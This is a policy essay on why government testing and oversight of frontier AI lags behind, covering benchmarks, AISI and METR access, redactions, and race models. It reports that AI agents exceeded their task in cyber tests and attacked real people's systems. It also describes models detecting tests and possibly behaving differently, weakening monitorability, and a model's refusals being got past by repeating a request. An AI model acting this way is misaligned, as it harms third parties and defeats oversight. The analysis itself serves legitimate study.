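General reasoning tests have not lasted any longer. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment in it and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, write that models often exhaust leading benchmarks within two years of release, so ARC-AGI-3 was short-lived even by that standard. But how saturated the test looks again depends on the setup. OpenAI called it saturated after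 reporting a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was still well short of a full score on the standard setup.

METR has had the same trouble. To estimate a model's time horizon, it needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and by January 2026 it had relatively few that the newest models could not do (METR, 2026). With so few failures, a couple of odd tasks or a different way of fitting the curve can change the estimate a lot, so METR's statistical correction in March changed the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

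The longer tasks that METR introduced in November raised that limit but did not solve the problem. Kinniment and colleagues reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models can still fail at work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people on a task that involved scoring philosophical arguments. But no computer can mark such work. METR's researchers had to score the AI-designed tests themselves, so their finding that none was useful rests on the opinion of a few experts. Those experts are expensive, and others might disagree with them.

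### The rising cost of comparison with people

Suppose a tester wants 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, and wants two people to attempt each. That is 3,200 hours of work, or more than a year and a half for one full-time employee, even if nobody gives up. A hundred people could finish in about a week. But to keep the same number of tasks at the limit of what models can do, the tester has to lengthen the tasks as fast as models' time horizons grow, and the hours of human work grow at the same rate.

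Hiring more people speeds up the comparison only up to a point, because one person has to do each task from beginning to end. A one-month task takes a month whatever the budget, and in that time the models' horizon, the length of task they can complete, would grow by about a fifth.

An alternative is to keep the task fixed and measure how much a model helps people with it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model further. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This method doesn't require a task that is too hard for the model, and each session still takes eight hours however good the models become. But the result compares only two models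 on one task. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power station would need a different and much more delicate experiment.

### Findings that go out of date

AISI's results for Mythos Preview were out of date within about a month, because a newer version with the same name took over The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, twice as often. A regulator who approves a model by name could therefore be approving a version that nobody has tested.

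A model can also become more capable after a test, without being changed, if it is allowed to use more tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. AISI limited each attempt on its earlier ranges to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o's progress flattened early, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber kept improving rapidly past one million tokens. A modest token budget was therefore enough for a fair estimate of the most GPT-4o could do, but the newer models' results depend partly on the tester's budget, and a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service may have a larger one.

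Better software around the model can have a similar effect, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest. Evaluators would therefore need to state which version, tools and amount of computation they tested, and limit their conclusions to that combination. This matters most for open-weight models, because users can keep adding tools and computation for years after the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

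### When the model makes testing harder

More capable models also need more careful handling. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had gone well beyond their task during one of its cyber tests and acted against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

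The pause was sensible, but it took staff from several teams away from other work while companies kept building new models. Some precautions also make a test less realistic. Zero Energy had no internet access, so the models lacked information and tools that an intruder could find online. This is one reason to think the test understated what the models could do.

AISI has also found that some models can tell when they are being tested. In October 2026, its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* noted that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested. This is a serious problem for tests of conduct, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. It is less of a problem for tests of ability in which the model is plainly trying to succeed.

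Testers have relied on a model's written reasoning to learn why it acted as it did, but this is also becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that let overseers catch a model doing something undesirable, and found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If the trend continues, testers will need more evidence to reach the same confidence, and gathering it will take longer.

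### Whether testing can speed up too

AI also helps testers. METR uses language models to search for cheating, and people then look at the flagged runs. OpenAI runs automated attacks on its own safeguards to find jailbreaks. Automation works best where a computer can check the outcome, as it can when a model tries to take control of a program. AISI could rerun Zero Energy on every new version of a model for a few thousand dollars.

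Automation has helped much less with designing tests, which is the slow part. METR has a poor opinion of AI-designed tests, though that may change as models improve. When models are used to judge other models, someone also has to establish that the judge is reliable, and a judge with the same blind spots as the model being tested won't detect them.

Testers can also refresh an existing test instead of designing a new one. In an example from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's release, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The new flaws may have been harder, or the old ones may have been in the model's training data, but the rebuilt test could again distinguish a better model from a worse one. In a RAND study drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, Sarma and colleagues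 recommend benchmarks with new questions every month, tests that a computer generates as they run, and secret question sets under strict access controls. Refreshing tests suits hacking because people keep discovering real software flaws, but biology has no comparable supply of new test material that is also safe to use.

Shared public tools would help countries that can't afford an institute like AISI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation than in institutions, though it used only public information and may have missed secret government work. It proposes sharing evaluation tools and standard methods, which would let a small country run a respectable test without first spending five months building it. Test questions are harder to share, because once a test is public, its answers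 can end up in training data and developers can tune their models to it. Governments would do better to publish the software and methods and exchange the questions privately.

Formal proof does not remove the need to test AI models, because it requires an exact statement of what to prove. A computer-checked proof covers every case that its statement describes, including cases no tester would think of, and it remains valid until somebody changes the program. An engineer can specify which machines on a network may communicate, and a checker working from such a specification might have caught the configuration mistake in Zero Energy. But nobody has written an equally exact definition of helping with a biological weapon, so no proof can show that a model that answers questions in ordinary language won't do it. Proof can still make test environments and potential targets more secure.

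Continuous testing is the most direct way to deal with findings that go out of date. Testers would return to each model after release with better tools and more computation, and would test every new version, as AISI did with Mythos Preview in May. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes powerful enough to transform society in the late 2020s. Repeated tests would give defenders earlier warning and let a company tighten its safeguards or withdraw a model it still controls. They can't replace testing before release, because an attacker may find a dangerous ability before testers do and nobody can recall open weights. They also require access to every version for as long as people use the model, and for most frontier models only the developer can provide that access.

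## What governments cannot see inside private companies

Governments have to ask developers for access because companies now do most of the leading research. In 1964 the US federal government paid for about two-thirds of the country's research and development, according to the National Science Foundation. By 2022 it paid for less than a fifth, and businesses paid for about three-quarters. Federal spending grew over that period, but business spending grew much faster.

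The shift in AI was faster and went further. Until 2014, university researchers released most notable machine-learning models. For 2022, Stanford University's AI Index counted 32 from industry and three from academia, and by 2024 companies produced nearly 90% of notable models.

The cost of computing is much of the reason governments cannot see AI development inside private companies. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity had risen from about 40% in 2019 to about 80%. It also estimated that the hardware in Colossus, a single site owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $7 billion. By comparison, Britain spent £225 million on its public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, and the US government spent about $600 million on El Capitan, which mainly simulates nuclear weapons.

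This shift has left governments short of information, expertise and legal authority, and fixing one shortage does little for the others. For example, Parliament could give AISI new legal powers in a single act, but AISI would still need experienced evaluators to use them.

### Unreleased models, internal use and incidents

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an unreleased system, Model 2, which the company considered slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5.

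Officials who follow only public launches can therefore misjudge how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Including recent internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend, and raises the estimate of Anthropic's current pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier pace.

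Outsiders also know little about how companies use AI in their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code. Assuming that each new line was as good as an old one, Kwa (2026) concluded from the figure that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and no one outside Anthropic can inspect the code to settle the question.

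Incidents may be the most worrying thing governments cannot see, because the company itself may not know about them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and that they contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

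To its credit, Anthropic disclosed all this voluntarily. But nobody noticed the January break-in for seven months, and a request from outsiders led to the discovery. A duty to report incidents would not have helped during those months, because Anthropic did not know about the break-in. An outside body with a right to examine the logs might have found it sooner.

### Expertise and pay

In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, on top of salaries.

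AISI is well funded compared with its peers, with a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for 2024 for the AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had just over 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists.

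Low pay has been less of an obstacle than these figures suggest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that AISI has brought top technical people into government despite paying less than industry. Some are probably attracted by the chance to test the best models before release. If so, losing access to models would make AISI less attractive to recruits.

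Governments can also build up expertise and then abolish it. In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) so that members would not have to rely on the executive branch and lobbyists for technical advice. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. The office produced about 750 studies, some of them influential. Its 1983 review of research on lie detectors found little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them that way.

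Critics complained that the studies took too long and duplicated other agencies' work. Some Republicans also thought the office leaned towards the Democrats, partly because it had doubted President Reagan's plans for missile defence. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped the office's funding, then about $22 million a year. Congress never repealed the law that created the office.

The complaint that the OTA was slow would be more serious today. Its studies often took 18 months or more, and if AI's time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would double five times in 18 months. A revived OTA that worked the old way could not have kept up with individual models, but legislators could still have asked it about companies' claims about what their models could do. Congress gave up that source of advice to save a very small part of its budget.

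### What AISI can require

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation and that, until then, the institute depends on companies' goodwill. In the autumn of 2026, AISI lost its early access for 17 days after a request from the White House.

Access doesn't give AISI any say over a release either. AISI examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not properly test the final configuration of the model's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe, and that the company had no obligation to listen to AISI anyway. The second problem matters more, because OpenAI could have fixed the first by giving AISI another week and still ignored the result.

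### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has no legal powers either, but in 2026 it obtained some of the deepest access any outsider has had to a frontier company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

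METR worked from Anthropic's records instead of testing the unreleased models itself. The records included the date each model became available to most employees, so METR could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the released ones.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of tasks varies, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

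When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later increase look bigger than it was.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

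In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for the training run. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

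Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that confidential information would not speed up other developers. METR could say where it had relied on the removed material, and it published a table describing what it could not discuss, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow research. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer.

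These redactions matter because the public evidence is weak on its own. The benchmark analysis alone can't rule out a figure of 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. METR's judgment that the true figure was about two rested partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. An official outside the company can reasonably believe METR, but can't check its reasoning. The redacted details about bottlenecks would also be the most useful for predicting whether the acceleration will continue.

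Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". A model reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

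METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a filing for its share offering, Anthropic said only that it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company had already crossed it, though she had not seen the unredacted report. METR's figure of 1.9 is not enough to determine whether it had, because the comparison period may not contain the fastest sustained rate that the policy refers to. But a regulator with only the public risk report would have thought Anthropic was safely below the threshold, when it may already have crossed it.

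### What METR's October review could confirm

A few weeks earlier, METR had published a much narrower review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report.

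Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They could not confirm that Anthropic's training or safeguards had made the models safe, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

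If the models were safe mostly because they were limited in capability, this reassurance weakens with each more capable model. METR's own figures suggest that more capable models were arriving about twice as fast as before.

Anthropic could have blocked this review or cut parts of it, but it made no redactions. METR saw far less of the company in October than in November, so Anthropic had less to remove. Companies also seem more willing to let outsiders discuss how their agents might misbehave than how they build better models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from a few cases that METR identified, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

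### Degrees of outside access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and time to study it. With black-box access, testers send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access shows them some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets them examine all of its workings and train it further.

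Each step makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability. A model may refuse every request about weapons and still have the knowledge, which further training could bring out. Testers also need time to design tests for a specific model. AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had little chance to do this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because they had less than a week with it.

| Access | What an outsider can learn | What can stay hidden |
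|---|---|---|
| Public use | How the released model behaves with its safeguards on | Abilities that the safeguards block, and every unreleased model |
| Deeper model access before release | What the model can do with safeguards off, and abilities that questioning alone misses | How the company trained the model and uses it internally |
| Internal documents | The company's own test results, known problems and reasons for thinking a model safe | Anything the company failed to notice or write down |
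| Staff inside the company | Trends across unreleased models, and answers from the people who built them | Anything the company declines to show, and from the public, anything it redacts |

One kind of access does not necessarily include another. METR's staff inside Anthropic never used the unreleased models, while AISI tests models in depth without learning much about the company. A government that wanted to know whether a model could attack a power station would need deep access to that model. Records and interviews would be more useful for learning whether AI research was accelerating.

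A competent reader can learn a good deal from documents. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests, because the report's evidence was not enough to support that conclusion.

Placing evaluators inside a company is the newest arrangement. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received desks and company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact sensitive findings.

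OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The restriction on publishing what employees say is a handicap, because talking to them is the main benefit of working on site.

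### Indicators that only companies can supply

To follow the automation of AI research, officials need figures that most companies don't publish. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators. Outsiders can use public sources to estimate a few of them, such as how many researchers a company employs and, roughly, how it uses its computing power. They can also test released models on research tasks.

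Governments need information from the company to measure most of the other indicators. Only the company knows how its researchers divide their time, what its AI agents have permission to do and how often people let AI make important research decisions. It also holds the records of agents trying to evade their instructions and of AI errors that human reviewers missed. Another indicator is the share of research spending that goes to computing and other capital instead of staff, which should rise as AI replaces researchers.

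Several of these figures mean little alone. Researchers who hand more decisions to AI may have found it reliable, but if the number of undetected errors rises at the same time, they are probably losing control of the work. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to track indicators together. They also want governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps with published totals for the whole industry, and suggest that governments collect data on how companies divide their computing, among other figures. METR had hoped to check part of this at Anthropic, but the company cancelled that work.

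### The companies' case and the risk of dependence

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic argues that some information would help malicious actors and that some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details could show other companies how to move faster. If he is right, publishing them would harm the public as well as the company, because faster rivals would leave governments even less time to assess and govern the technology.

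Outside evaluators also create security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and, in May, tried to reach its internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but called both incidents near-misses. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another.

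Companies can also argue that they understand their models better than any ministry does. This is usually true, but the break-in that Anthropic overlooked for seven months shows the argument's limits.

These are much better reasons for keeping information from the public than for keeping it from a few officials. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use, including temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. Mowshowitz has endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. Governments can leak or lose secrets too, so a government would need to protect the documents at least as well as the company did.

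*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cautions that disclosure has limits. COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque mainly because its maker treats the method as a trade secret. If the maker published the method, a statistician could check it. A frontier model that recognises tests and changes its behaviour would remain hard to judge even if officials had every file. Most of what METR could not publish was opaque because it was secret, as with COMPAS, so a right to see it would have helped.

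Another weakness of voluntary access is that the company can end it. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. In its November assessment, it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire, another of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion.

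So far METR has been willing to criticise the companies it evaluates, and it called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate. But a tester that depends on a company's cooperation can also avoid asking for a document it expects the company to refuse, and readers would never find out. A legal right of access would make it safer to ask, provided the government had people who knew which document to ask for.

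## How competition between states and companies limits oversight

A government with a legal right to inspect AI developers might still hesitate to use it, because inspections take time and developers in other countries may not face them. Companies also worry about falling behind competitors, so states and companies can both end up taking less care than they would like.

### Who pays for caution

Suppose three more weeks of testing would cost a company $100 million in sales, mostly because customers would go to a rival that had already launched. The testing would prevent $300 million of expected damage, but only $30 million of that would have fallen on the company. The company would therefore be $70 million worse off if it did the extra testing.

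If both companies waited, fewer customers would leave, and the delay might cost each company only $20 million. Both would then gain from testing. But each could gain more by launching while the other waited, so they need an enforceable agreement to wait.

A parliament can solve this problem for the companies it governs by making them all wait, but no parliament governs both American and Chinese developers. A country that acts alone bears all the disadvantages of its caution while sharing the benefits with every other country, and a rival may take the lead.

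Competing companies still take some precautions. Leading developers have voluntarily let AISI test their models, and they have reason to prevent data leaks because a bank won't buy a model that leaks its records. But competition discourages precautions that are expensive and mainly protect people who aren't the company's customers.

### The race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

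A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

How much safety teams choose depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each chooses *s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*).
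- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *e*).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses *s* = its lead over the second team / *e*.

If a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses full safety. To see where the last formula comes from, suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the second team could win with a level just under 0.1. It would take that gamble because it would prefer a small chance of safe success to certain defeat. To stay in front, the leader therefore can't choose a safety level higher than its lead of 0.2.

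With a maximum capability of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when enmity is very low and each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.1, adding a third team lowers the risk from about 39% to 37.5%, because the winner is likely to be more capable and more capable teams choose more safety.

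More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Once they know how close they are to each other, each can work out the smallest cut in safety that would put it ahead. The columns for an enmity of 0.5 show that knowing every team's capability is not always worse than knowing only one's own.

These results depend on strong assumptions: teams choose once and can't make agreements, each judges its own risk correctly, and the first to finish wins everything. In commercial AI, the lead has changed several times, and a company that causes an accident this year has to sell its next product to the same customers. This gives it a reason to be careful that the theoretical model leaves out. But a developer may also underestimate its own risk, which would increase the danger.

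Working on safety also doesn't always make a developer fall behind its rivals. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that can get computing power for safety research by serving customers less, instead of by slowing the development of stronger models. In an illustrative scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability, but customers lose about two months' worth of services. Gan models only one company, though, and in a competitive market those customers could leave for a rival.

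Rivals cannot check whether others are keeping an agreement to be careful without information about them, so the result about information does not justify complete secrecy. They might do best to share accident reports and methods for making models safer, while being more careful about details that reveal who is ahead or how to catch up.

### Closely matched rivals

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a model of a race between states by Stafford and colleagues (2022) that combines features of arms races and patent races. In the model, states weigh the power a technology would give them against the risk of a catastrophe. They don't know how the race will go, and being first brings an advantage. Under these assumptions, races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

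The formula for a leader's safety level helps explain why states have more reason to cut corners on safety in a close race. A state far ahead can be careful and still win, while a state far behind will probably lose even if it cuts corners. When two states are close, a small reduction in safety can decide who wins.

Stafford and colleagues also found that investing in safety can increase the risk, because it may encourage states to deploy less mature systems sooner. This can happen only if states are free to choose when they deploy. If they had to meet a fixed standard first, better safety methods would help them meet it without giving them a reason to lower it.

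Both models are about incentives, and the percentages in the table aren't forecasts. But the models suggest that a government should consider how large a lead is as well as who holds it.

### What additional powers change

An international agreement becomes harder to reach as more countries take part, because distrust between any two can delay the rest. The number of pairs grows from one with two countries to 21 with seven. A single country outside the agreement may also give developers somewhere to move.

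Frontier developers would find it harder to relocate than most software companies, because they need enormous data centres. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A developer could move its headquarters to a country with looser rules in a few months, but it would struggle to find as much computing power there. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore cover most of the hardware, even if many smaller countries stayed out.

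That concentration matters much less once someone publishes a trained model. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and people can send an open-weight model across borders as easily as any other file. A country can forbid its companies from selling a dangerous capability, but its residents may still be able to download it from abroad.

### How far open-weight models trail

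How soon that happens depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, AISI matched each open model with closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. It used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, and gave every model five attempts per task. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

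AISI considers the result on simulated networks weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model AISI tested, occasionally refused a task but complied after AISI repeated the request a few times.

Other measurements give similar or shorter gaps. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used Epoch AI's cyber index and a newer model, GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind in general capability on 3 December.

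Models only months apart can differ greatly in ability. When AISI and its US counterpart CAISI jointly tested the earlier Kimi K3, it never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The leading US models did so 20 times. A US official has accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, of training it on the answers of an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain the weakness, because Anthropic's safeguards would have kept advanced hacking out of those answers. If so, restricting a closed model could also slow its open imitators, but the weakness may have other causes.

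The gap roughly limits how long a national restriction can work. In June 2026 the United States briefly stopped foreigners from using Claude Mythos 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters became public in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equal on three new simulated networks, though neither could complete AISI's hardest one. If the restriction on Mythos 5 had lasted into the autumn, it would have kept this level of ability from the public for about five months.

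Five months is still useful if defenders use it to repair their systems with the best closed models. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from repairs that had not yet reached users. Getting those repairs to users sooner would have stopped the attacks. But a restriction that also shuts out foreign defenders wastes much of that time, because hospitals and banks in allied countries will face the same open model when it is released.

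### The dispute over British testing

Anthropic's US government partners and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch in June 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, without giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that only US organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners.

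On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day.

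On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request, so developers could again give Britain early access. Representatives of President Trump and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Early access resumed by November, when AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

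The sequence of events is well documented, but there is little evidence of the motives. A senior US official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models. The official also gave a blunter reason, "because they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) notes that Politico relied on this official and one other unnamed person.

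The same policy may explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, and the company's remark about working with the US government is consistent with that. But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week, so the US can't have been blocking every model from Britain at the time. The US government may have finished its own review of Astra first, or Anthropic may have decided independently to withhold Mythos 5.1.

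Another theory is that Anthropic was punishing AISI for a test in July, in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people's software. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) points out that Anthropic gave no reason for its decision and did not connect it to the test. The timing alone is poor evidence that the test was the reason. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes fears of a "protectionist" trend. This is also an interpretation, but it has some support. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that "globalist" organisations should not interfere with American models.

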